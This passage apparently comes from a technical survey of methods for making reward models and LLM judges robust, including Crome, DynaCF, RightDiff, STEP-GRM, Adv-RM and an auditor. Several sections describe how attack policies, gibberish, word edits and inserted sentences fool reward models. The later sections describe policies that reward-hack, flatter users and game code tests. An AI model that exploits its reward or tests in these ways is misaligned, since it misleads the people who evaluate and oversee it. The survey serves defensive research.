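4. Put pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and label them ties.
5. Keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

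The conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* gives an example in which the user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. One rewrite of the rejected answer explains how greenhouse gases trap heat, which makes it more accurate but also longer. Training only on pairs like this rewrite and the original could teach the model to prefer longer answers. Adding ties, which are pairs of answers that should score equally, counteracts this. In one tie, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy are paired with a question about serial-port standards. Neither answer helps with that question, so the model should score them equally regardless of length.

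Crome uses the Bradley-Terry loss for pairs with a winner. For ties, where d is the difference between the two scores, the loss should be

tie loss = −½ · [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

This has the same effect as entering the pair twice with opposite labels. The formula in the 2025 version of the paper has an extra minus sign that would push tied scores apart if used as printed.

The experiments used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with Gemini 2.0 Flash writing the new responses. The table gives RewardBench accuracies in per cent for scalar reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT:

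| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| RRM | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Crome | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

Crome had a higher average than RRM in all six combinations of base model and reward model type. Its lead was largest and most consistent on Safety, at 6.5 to 12.4 points. On Chat Hard it scored lower than RRM in three of the six, which again suggests that RRM's off-topic pairs prepare a model better for that section.

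Its advantage on reworded text is smaller than it first appears. On a reconstruction of reWordBench, Crome did best on 21 of 23 transformations. In a separate run, the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote the new pairs, and the paper gives average accuracy before and after the transformations:

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 17.9 |
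| Crome | 85.2 | 67.9 | 17.3 |

Crome leads RRM by 2.6 points on the original pairs and by 3.2 points on the transformed ones. Most of its lead on reWordBench therefore comes from higher baseline accuracy, and only a little from greater stability.

The researchers also tried ties that change style more directly. In one variant, the language model rewrites the rejected response to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style, and the rewritten and chosen responses count as a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, while ties using unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Every kind of tie they tested worked better than none. Using unrelated questions avoids the risk, also present with paraphrases, that a rewrite gets the content wrong.

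In best-of-n selection, as n rose from 4 to 32, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick rose from 28% to 45%, and the share in which it preferred RRM's rose from 14% to 22%. The paper takes the widening gap as a sign that Crome copes better with rare style features, which are more likely to turn up among many candidates. But ties fell from 58% to 33%. Excluding ties, Crome won 66% to 67% of comparisons at every n, so its relative advantage hardly changed.

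The paper also proves that the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of real quality attributes and only logarithmically on the number of style features. The proof assumes that changing a quality never changes style. The global warming example breaks this assumption because the more accurate answer is also longer, so the theorem is better read as motivation than as a guarantee.

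### DynaCF: less weight for pairs that depend on style

DynaCF needs no new preference labels. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited responses only to measure how much the current model relies on style. Before training, a program makes versions of each chosen response with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. Simple checks discard versions that drift too far from the original, and edits to maths and code must preserve elements such as numbers. During training, the method scores the edited versions against the unchanged rejected response and computes

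s = average change in margin + μ · share of edits that reverse the ranking

weight = max( 0.1, 1 − s )

The first term uses the absolute change in the margin for each edit, and μ sets the penalty for a reversal. If the only edit lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.9, then s = 0.3 and the pair counts for 0.7 of its usual weight in the Bradley-Terry loss. A pair with no valid edit keeps its full weight.

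The earlier toy dataset shows why this can help. The chosen response is one style unit more elaborate in 80 pairs and one unit plainer in the other 20. Removing the extra style changes the margin only in the 80 pairs, because the chosen responses in the other 20 have none to remove. At a style weight of 0.3, the 80 pairs count as much as 56 would. At 0.75, they count as much as 20, the same as the plainer group. The pairs that encourage the model to rely on style therefore have less influence on training as that reliance grows.

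Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the first three columns from RM-Bench:

| Model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, standard | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| 8B, standard | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
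| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

Accuracy rose on normal and hard pairs and barely changed on easy ones, as one would hope. But the smaller model still scores 50% on hard pairs, so style influences it about as strongly as correctness does. Half of that model's overall gain on RM-Bench comes from Safety, where the errors aren't subtle, and its Code score improved by only 0.8 points. The larger model gained less, and its improvement on RewardBench 2 is negligible. Both models remain far behind the current RM-Bench leaders, although those were trained on far more data.

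The timing of the measurement matters. Computing the weights once, before training, gave a hard accuracy of 38.5%, below the 41.3% of standard training. Measuring once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%. Repeated updates worked better, and accuracy rose with their frequency. An untrained reward model hasn't learned which features predict the label, so its response to an edit is a poor guide to the shortcuts it will later use.

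DynaCF can reduce the influence of misleading pairs, but it can't add an error that the dataset never contained. It also checks style only in the chosen response, so it won't detect when a rejected response loses because its tone is odd.

### RightDiff: a judge that lists differences first

An LLM judge can write down its comparison, which gives developers something more to train than the final choice. For RightDiff, Chen, Huang and colleagues train a judge to work in four stages within one output:

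1. List the differences between the responses, quote the text that shows them, and mark each difference as material or immaterial.
2. Turn the material differences into criteria that don't reveal which response is better.
3. Compare the responses on each criterion and pick a winner or a tie.
4. Weigh these results and choose the better response.

In the train problem from the previous section, the difference between 72 and 75 km/h would be material, while a heading and bold type would be immaterial. A suitable criterion would require the speed to equal distance divided by time, though the judge would still have to do the division correctly.

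#### Training data

The training data come from about 109,000 preference pairs, including maths steps paired with wrong alternatives and programs paired with versions containing an inserted bug. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, writes the example evaluations in four separate calls. When it writes the criteria, it receives the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses, so it can't tailor a criterion to a response it has already chosen. The researchers discard an evaluation if its verdict contradicts the original label or a quotation doesn't match the response.

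The judge first learns to imitate 50,000 of these evaluations. It then judges each remaining pair eight times, and the researchers keep pairs that it gets right two to six times. A pair that the judge gets right half the time has a 93% chance of passing this filter, compared with 6% for one that it gets right 95% of the time. The filter also removes pairs that the judge nearly always gets wrong. Some of those will have wrong labels, but others will contain errors that the judge can't yet detect. The researchers then train the judge with reinforcement learning on 5,000 of the pairs that pass.

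#### A reward for the right reasons

During reinforcement learning, a second model compares the judge's stated differences and criteria with reference evidence from the example evaluations. The reward is

reward = correct verdict (1 or 0) · total match score / number of reference items

Suppose the judge matches two of four reference items, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. A correct verdict then receives (0.9 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.375, and a wrong one receives 0. A judge that picks the right train answer because it is shorter also receives 0 if none of its reasons match.

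Two rules make the match score harder to inflate. Each claim can match only one reference item, so one vague statement can't earn credit several times. The number of counted claims can't exceed the number of reference items, so a long list of guesses doesn't help.

The ablations use an 8-billion-parameter judge. The first two score columns give accuracy in per cent, the third gives the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence, and the last gives the average number of differences listed:

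| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, unmatched reasons | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Reward for verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
| Verdict and evidence added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| No limit on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| No one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Full RightDiff | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

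Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style often favors the wrong response. This would be expected if the judge had learned to guess from style. Adding the rewards for the verdict and the comments worked less well than multiplying them, because a judge could still earn credit for plausible comments after choosing the wrong response.

Reinforcement learning with the full reward raises the judge's RM-Bench score by 2.6 points over imitation alone. The paper gives no scores for the untrained base model or the 397-billion-parameter teacher, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the four-stage format and how much from imitating a far larger model.

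### Whether RightDiff leads the field

Chen, Huang and colleagues claim that RightDiff surpasses all open reward models and leading proprietary judges. This holds only for the average of two benchmarks and against the models in their table. The proprietary judges in that table are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how RightDiff compares with the frontier models of 2026.

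Even in that table, GPT-4o and three scalar reward models score higher on RewardBench. Other tables contain further competitors. Liu, Miao and colleagues list two scalar models from 2024 that have a higher average than RightDiff. So does STEP-GRM, a similar judge with the same first author, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained on much the same data. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

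| Evaluator | In RightDiff's table | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff-Qwen3-8B | Yes | 86.1 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 86.7 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Yes | 90.4 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 92.5 | 70.1 | 81.3 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 92.9 | 70.0 | 81.5 |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | No | 87.2 | 75.7 | 81.5 |

The most important omission is that Chen, Huang and colleagues don't compare RightDiff with Skywork-Reward-V2, which they cite as the source of some of their training data. Skywork-Reward-V2's best 8-billion-parameter model averages 96.0% on RM-Bench, 20 points above RightDiff. That score may partly reflect training on similar prompts, but a gap this large needs an explanation before anyone can call RightDiff state of the art.

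RightDiff's strength is mainly in chat. It scores 73.1% on RM-Bench's chat questions, against 67.2% for GPT-4o, and its 82.6% on Chat Hard is the highest in its table. On code it scores 63.2%, slightly below GPT-4o. Listing differences helps when the decisive one is visible in the text, but two programs can differ in many places, and the judge has to work out which difference changes the output. RightDiff also runs with its base model's longer reasoning mode switched off, and that mode might have helped the judge find the difference that matters.

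Policies trained on RightDiff's verdicts improved modestly. After DPO with its preferences, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 56.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 55.1% when the preferences came from an older Skywork reward model. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

A judge can choose a response for its style and then write reasons to fit. Chen, Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of this by checking the steps that lead to the verdict. Their judge, STEP-GRM, writes criteria and states which response is better on each one before it chooses. During training, a separate small model receives the two responses and only one criterion at a time, and the judge earns a reward when the two models agree on that criterion. The small model never receives the judge's final choice, so the judge can't earn this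 reward simply by making every criterion support the winner. The judge also learns from reference criteria, which it doesn't need after training.

The researchers compared versions of the judge with evaluations based on human feedback in HelpSteer3. The table gives the scores in per cent:

| Training | Correct final verdict | Criteria consistent with human feedback | Correct result on matched criteria |
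|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Reward for verdict only | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| STEP-GRM without the one-criterion check | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict improved its verdicts but made its reasons worse. Chen, Huang and colleagues found the same on their version of HelpSteer3, where verdict accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1% while the share of human reasons that the judge recovered fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. So developers can't assume that a judge's explanations are improving because its accuracy is.

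The two papers share a first author, most of their training data and a reliance on Qwen models to turn human comments into reference evaluations, so they are not independent evidence. Their results on style traps differ. Rewarding only the verdict lowered RightDiff's RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but raised that of a 4-billion-parameter STEP-GRM judge by 1.1, so judges that give weaker reasons are not always less accurate.

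These scores also don't show whether the reasons cause the verdict. A judge that chose first and then described the right differences would do well on every measure in the table. A more direct test, which neither paper reports, would change the written evaluation before the judge reaches its conclusion. For example, a tester could reverse the result on the decisive criterion and see whether the judge's choice changes as it continues from there. Reversing the result on an immaterial criterion would serve as a control.

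For now, a judge's explanation is useful mainly as a list of claims to check. Even the full STEP-GRM gives the wrong result on about a third of the criteria that match human feedback, so its individual reasons are less reliable than its final verdict.

### Choosing a method and paying for it

| Method | Suitable for | What it adds | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Scalar and pairwise reward models | Off-topic responses and ties | Two training runs and a large scoring run |
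| Crome | Scalar and pairwise reward models | Changes in one quality and ties | Language model calls to write and check the pairs |
| DynaCF | Scalar reward models | New weights for existing pairs | Extra scoring during training |
| RightDiff or STEP-GRM | LLM judges that compare two responses | Supervised reasons | A large teacher, reinforcement learning and long outputs |

For a scalar reward model that relies too much on style, DynaCF takes the least compute to try. Scoring two edited versions of each chosen response adds roughly a third to training compute, assuming the usual rule of thumb that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. The edits come from simple rules.

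RRM also needs no language model to write data. But by the same rule of thumb, training the first model, scoring half of the new pairs and training on 2.4 million pairs takes nearly seven times as much computation as the original run. RRM is most worthwhile when the reward model still accepts answers to the wrong question, which good reward models rarely do.

Crome is the best of the three methods when the reward model overlooks differences in quality, because only Crome creates new examples of such differences. The paper's diagram shows five improved and five worsened rewrites per original pair, so 10,000 pairs could require 100,000 rewrites, plus the checks described in the previous section. An open model can write the rewrites more cheaply. With Gemma-3-27B-IT instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pairwise model's average RewardBench score fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, still above RRM's.

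RightDiff and STEP-GRM suit judges whose verdicts people will read and contest. RightDiff calls the teacher four times per pair, which implies at least 436,000 calls for 109,000 pairs. Choosing the pairs for reinforcement learning then takes about 472,000 trial judgments, far more than the 25,600 that the judge writes during reinforcement learning. STEP-GRM's check is less demanding, because a 4-billion-parameter model trained to judge one criterion at a time worked better than a 32-billion-parameter model without that training.

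These judges also use more compute every time they run. To rank eight responses to a prompt, a scalar model computes eight scores, while a pairwise judge that compares every pair in both orders writes 56 evaluations. At RightDiff's limit of 2,048 tokens per evaluation, that could total about 115,000 tokens. This is practical for an audit or for labelling a fixed set of DPO pairs, but rarely for reinforcement learning, where the policy writes new responses at every step.

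## Adversarial training of reward models

The methods in the previous section mostly address flaws that a developer already suspects, such as a preference for elaborate answers. Adversarial training instead searches automatically for the reward model's mistakes and trains them away. It repeats four steps:

1. Search for responses that the current reward model scores too highly.
2. Pair each one, as the rejected response, with a good response to the same prompt.
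3. Add these pairs to the original preference data and retrain the reward model.
4. Attack the new reward model, and stop when the search no longer succeeds.

Master-RM amounts to a single round of this, except that a failed training run exposed the weakness and no search was needed.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The model scored gibberish found by an automated search above GPT-5's answers in 97.6% to 100% of cases, but never scored random text above them. Training this model with random text as the rejected responses would therefore teach it little.

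### How Adv-RM finds overrated responses

Adv-RM is the method that Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) present in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. It trains a language model, the attack policy, to write responses that the target reward model overrates. A high score alone doesn't show that a response is overrated, so Adv-RM also consults a second reward model. The attack policy's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

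target(x, y) − λ · second(x, y), if target(x, y) > T(x)

target(x, y) − C, otherwise

Here T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt, written by the model the attack policy started from. The constant C is large enough that a response scoring below T(x) always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it.

The weight λ is about 10, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than a high score from the target. Suppose the target gives one response 6 and another 1, while the second model gives them 2 and −3. The target's score is 4 points higher for both responses, but both models score the first response above average. With λ = 10, the first response gets a reward of 6 − 20 = −14 and the second gets 1 + 30 = 31, so the attack policy learns to write responses like the second response.

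The attack depended on both the unequal weighting of the two models and the threshold in its reward. With both in place, it succeeded 93% of the time in a controlled test. Weighting the models equally cut this to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero, presumably because the attack policy could then earn its reward by writing text that both models scored badly.

Bukharin and colleagues keep a response only if the target scores it above the threshold and the disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each surviving response becomes the rejected half of a pair. The chosen half is an ordinary response to the same prompt that the target scores above average. Nobody labels these pairs, so the method relies on the disagreement as evidence that the rejected response is worse.

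### When disagreement reveals poor quality

Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption with a gold judge, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They trained two smaller reward models on its preferences, varying only the random seed that set the data order. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses from the attack policy. Disagreement therefore accounts for about half of the variation in gold score among the attack responses and almost none among the ordinary ones.

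Both models were trained on many ordinary responses, so their remaining differences on these are mostly noise. Noise makes a score less certain but doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. Attack responses are unlike the training data, so the two models can score them very differently. The search also selects responses that the target rates highly and the second model rates badly. Among these, a larger disagreement mostly means a lower score from the second model, and the gold judge tends to agree with that model. The attack responses probably also vary more in quality than ordinary ones, which by itself makes a strong correlation easier to get.

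A common defence against reward hacking subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever several reward models disagree. For ordinary responses, this penalty mainly adds noise. Adv-RM uses disagreement only to pick out extreme cases and then trains on them.

Disagreement between two models can't reveal a mistake that both make. Two models that differ only in random seed share all their training data, including its shortcuts, so they will often make the same mistakes. To attack public reward models, Bukharin and colleagues used a separately developed model as the second one, which helps to the extent that its training data differed from the first model's.

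### What people and LLM judges made of the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the leading reward models of the time. An attack counts as successful if the target prefers the attack response while an independent judge prefers the ordinary one. The table gives success rates in per cent according to three kinds of judge:

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
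| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Four annotators judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which response. Because of this sample size, the last two human figures have margins of error of 10 to 11 points. The same annotators found that two simpler attacks, swapping words for synonyms and training a policy against the target for too long, succeeded only 13% to 24% of the time.

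Llama 3 405B's 24% for the second target is far below the human figure. The LLM judges had to prefer the same response in both orders, which lowers their figures somewhat, but DeepSeek-R1's figure under the same rule was much closer to the annotators'. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses may fool LLM judges too. The attack exploited this target's tolerance for nonsense in the middle of long text, and another model could easily overlook such nonsense. A developer who used only Llama 3 405B as the gold judge would have concluded that the attack mostly failed. It is therefore worth having people check a sample of an LLM's verdicts on attack responses before relying on it as the gold judge.

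The three targets had different weaknesses. The Skywork model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, and the largest model overrated text without punctuation. Attacks found on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks found on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. Another developer's adversarial responses are therefore a poor substitute for attacking one's own reward model.

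### What retraining achieved

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to a public preference dataset and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded, though the model may still have weaknesses that this attack can't find.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was then trained against the resulting reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against a standard reward model. It was also more stable than a policy trained with RRM, which was otherwise a strong competitor. RRM adds a different kind of pair, so developers can use both methods.

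In the controlled test with a gold judge, Adv-RM only slightly raised the peak quality that a policy reached. It mainly prevented the decline that followed the peak. A developer who always stopped training at the right moment would so gain little from Adv-RM, but in practice developers can't identify that moment because they have no gold score to track.

Policies did best when the reward model's training data included about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and did worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attack policy's responses because they are too alike.

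Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0% on RewardBench. Chat Hard rose from 61.2% to 64.0% and Reasoning from 89.4% to 90.7%, while Chat and Safety fell slightly. The researchers also chose each reward model's checkpoint using RewardBench, so both models' scores are somewhat inflated. This benchmark alone would give a developer almost no reason to prefer the adversarially trained model.

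### The cost of the search

Standard RLHF took 224 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM trains another policy, the attacker, and another reward model, which adds 224 hours. Two rounds bring the total to 672 hours, three times as many as standard RLHF.

The relative increase is much larger for someone who trains a reward model but no policy. Standard training would require 32 hours, and two rounds of adversarial training would raise that to 480, or 15 times as much. The increase is easier to justify for a reward model that will train several policies than for one that will only filter data or pick the best of a few answers.

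### Strange text and small errors

Adv-RM's negatives differ from the chosen responses in almost every respect. Its filter selects responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly, and these are typically visibly broken or bizarre. According to Xie and colleagues' analysis, pairs whose responses have distant internal representations produce large training updates, which may help explain why 1,000 such pairs are enough to change the reward model's behaviour.

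The same filter tends to exclude small errors. In the earlier train problem, suppose both reward models score an answer of 86.4 km/h about as highly as the correct 72. Because the scores agree, Adv-RM discards the wrong answer, even though training on a near-identical pair could correct this kind of mistake. This kind of adversarial training makes a reward model harder to exploit with strange text, but there is little reason to expect it to help the model detect one wrong number.

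Bukharin and colleagues tested small edits, but their result is weaker evidence about such edits than it might seem. One of their baselines, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms and keeps the versions that most increase the target's score. On held-out prompts, these versions met the standard criterion for success, a reversed preference, 18.8% of the time. The researchers note that a preference can reverse by chance when two responses are similar, so they added a strict criterion, which requires the target to score the response above average while the gold score is at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. No synonym attack met it, whereas Adv-RM's attack always did.

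Almost no small edit can meet the strict criterion. Synonyms are supposed to preserve meaning, so swapping a few words shouldn't turn an ordinary answer into one of the worst 2.5%. Even an edit that makes the answer wrong might not qualify, because the gold judge is itself a reward model and may barely lower its score for one false word. The 0% result therefore shows that synonym swaps rarely cause catastrophic misjudgements, but it doesn't show that the reward models detect small errors.

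### Small edits add up

Small edits become much more effective when an attacker makes many of them and checks the score each time. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edited rejected responses step by step until they outscored the chosen ones. The search allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates at each, or about 131,000 in total.

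Four attacks targeted reward models with 3 billion parameters. The first duplicates, deletes or swaps words and adds typos. The second uses the reward model's gradients to choose replacement words or word fragments. The third takes plausible replacements from another language model and doesn't need access to the reward model's internals. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeds if the score rises at all.

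They also compared several ways of training against these attacks. For typos, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, they made one alteration to each response during training and added a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

penalty = w · max( 0, r(x, altered) − r(x, original) )²

If the original scores 2.0 and the altered version 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the altered version scores 1.0, there is no penalty. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase loss instead penalises a score change in either direction. The one-sided penalty lets a reward model lower its score sharply when an edit damages an answer, so this training shouldn't teach it to overlook errors.

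Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the numerical representation of each token instead of the text. It shifts each representation slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains on the shifted version as well as the original. A fifth method trains the model to give paraphrases similar scores. The combined method uses all of these methods except the paraphrase training.

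The table shows how often each attack succeeded, in per cent, at medium training strength. The number in brackets is the average number of edits, with failed attacks counted as 512. Accuracy is the average of RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences:

| Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 | 63.3 |
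| Typos and word edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 | 62.7 |
| Combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 | 62.9 |

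No method stopped plausible swaps, which still succeeded against the combined model 97% of the time. Adversarial training only raised the number of edits this attack needed from 49 to 83. The test used 100 prompts whose responses the models already ranked correctly, with three rejected responses each, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Which kinds of robustness transfer

Training a reward model against one kind of edit also helps against others. Training on typos more than doubled the number of edits needed for typo attacks and nearly doubled it for gradient-guided swaps. Training on gradient-guided swaps similarly helped against other attacks, and training on inserted sentences slowed all three editing attacks. Training on paraphrases helped least, so a reward model that scores paraphrases consistently can still be easy to exploit by searching for the right words.

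Tamber and colleagues conclude that protection against edits doesn't reliably extend to inserted text, or vice versa. Their evidence comes mainly from search engines' ranking models, which they also tested. Training one such model on inserted sentences made it slightly easier to fool with edits, and stronger training on typos made it more vulnerable to inserted sentences. Reward models that gained one kind of protection mostly gained the other, although inserted sentences rarely raised their scores to begin with.

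The comparison may also overstate the combined method's advantage, because training strength mattered at least as much as variety. With a heavier penalty, training on gradient-guided swaps alone cut the success rate of typos to 30.3%, gradient-guided swaps to 42.0% and plausible swaps to 89.7%, all well below the combined method's figures at medium strength. This model's accuracy was 62.8%, almost the same as the combined model's 62.9%. The paper doesn't report attack results for the combined 3-billion-parameter model trained at high strength, so it is unclear which approach is better when both use the strongest setting. The combined method is clearly better against inserted sentences, which succeeded 0.03% of the time compared with 1.04%.

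A larger reward model isn't necessarily harder to attack. Typos and word edits succeeded against 86.0% of responses for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 1 billion parameters, 57.3% for the one with 3 billion and 84.0% for the one with 8 billion. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, none of the three had undergone adversarial training, yet the 3-billion-parameter model resisted typos about as well as the combined model in the table. Training on 26 million preference pairs may have given it some of the same protection.

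A low attack success rate is meaningful only alongside the number of candidates the attacker could try. When Tamber and colleagues attacked a search model with fewer candidates, typos succeeded 72.2% of the time against the standard version and 9.3% against a version trained to resist them. With 16 times as many candidates, the rates rose to 99.7% and 78.0%.

### Effects on accuracy and on policies

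These methods reduce ordinary accuracy little or not at all. In the table, accuracy stays within 0.6 points of the standard model's. For reward models with 8 billion parameters, combined training raised accuracy from 66.9% to 67.8% at medium strength and to 67.1% at high strength. However, neither benchmark tests near-identical pairs separately, so a small loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed.

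Policies trained with the more robust 8-billion-parameter reward models were slightly better. Gemini 3 Flash rated their answers better than those of policies trained with the standard reward model in about 46% of comparisons and worse in 39% to 43%. The average advantage was 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2, which was statistically significant.

The policies also drifted less from their starting point under the same KL penalty, which Tamber and colleagues interpret as reduced reward hacking. The policies could instead have drifted less because they learned less. The judge's preference makes that explanation less likely, but a gold score recorded throughout training would have been better evidence.

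This training takes less compute than Adv-RM because it needs no attack policy. Training a 3-billion-parameter reward model with the combined method took about 9 hours on four H100 GPUs, or about 36 GPU-hours. The two methods have not been compared directly, and Tamber and colleagues didn't test their models against Adv-RM's attack.

### Generating subtle errors adversarially

Adversarial training can produce ordinary-looking text. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), Juneja, Nathani and Wang train a generator to turn a correct step in a maths solution into a wrong one that a process reward model will accept. The generator receives +1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model receives +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each mistake. Training alternates between the two,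 so the errors become harder to detect as the reward model improves.

This combines the main advantages of near-identical pairs and adversarial search, because each wrong step starts from a correct one and the generator learns which errors this particular reward model misses. The reward model's training data are half correct steps and half wrong steps. The wrong steps come from both current and earlier versions of the generator so that the reward model doesn't forget old errors.

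A program labels each step by comparing it with a reference solution, checking details such as names, numbers and the order of operations. If this check is unreliable, the generator could earn rewards for harmless rewording that the program mistakes for an error. Relying on the check limits the method to tasks with reference solutions and gives the generator another component to exploit.

The paper reports that solvers scored 3.4 points higher on average when guided by the new reward model than by the strongest baseline, but the gain looks smaller in its main table. Averaging the five maths tests equally gives a lead of 1.8 to 2.9 points, depending on the solver, over ReST-MCTS, a rival method for training process reward models. The new method ties or does slightly worse on the test that most resembles the training data. Its advantage comes from the other tests, as would be expected if the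 generator had exposed the reward model to new kinds of error.

### Finding underrated answers as well

Adv-RM looks only for bad responses with high scores. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), also looks for good responses with low scores. To find these, it steers a well-behaved policy's choice of words towards a low reward. To find bad responses with high scores, it steers a policy trained on reversed preferences towards a high reward. REFORM labels each response as good or bad according to the policy that wrote it, so it doesn't need a second reward model, but the label is wrong whenever the steering changes the quality of the response.

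REFORM makes variants for only 5% of the original pairs, and each pair can supply two, so the dataset grows by about 10%. RRM's dataset grew eightfold in the same comparison. On average, REFORM's accuracy fell less than RRM's when the researchers padded, misspelled, repeated or capitalised parts of the responses, although REFORM did slightly worse than RRM with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had only 512 test pairs, so these losses could be due to chance.

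### Detecting exploitation instead of retraining

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate classifier, the auditor, to recognise responses that exploit it. The auditor reads the reward model's internal representations while an attack policy learns to earn high scores without being caught. Later, when an ordinary policy trains, the auditor's estimate that a response is genuine scales down its reward:

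adjusted reward = reward · (probability that the response is genuine)^γ

The exponent γ sets how strict the adjustment is. The table compares the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy measures how often the policy gives in when a user disputes a correct answer, and test gaming measures how often it exploits visible code tests instead of solving the problem. Both are in per cent, and lower is better:

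| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 |
| Standard reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 |
| Retrained on the attack policy's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 |

Adv-RM reduces both kinds of exploitation, but less than the alternatives. Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM's two reward models share the biases of their training data, so they don't disagree about a flattering answer. This fits the earlier point that Adv-RM finds strange text more easily than plausible mistakes. However, the auditor's developers made this comparison themselves, and no independent team has confirmed it in the work covered here.

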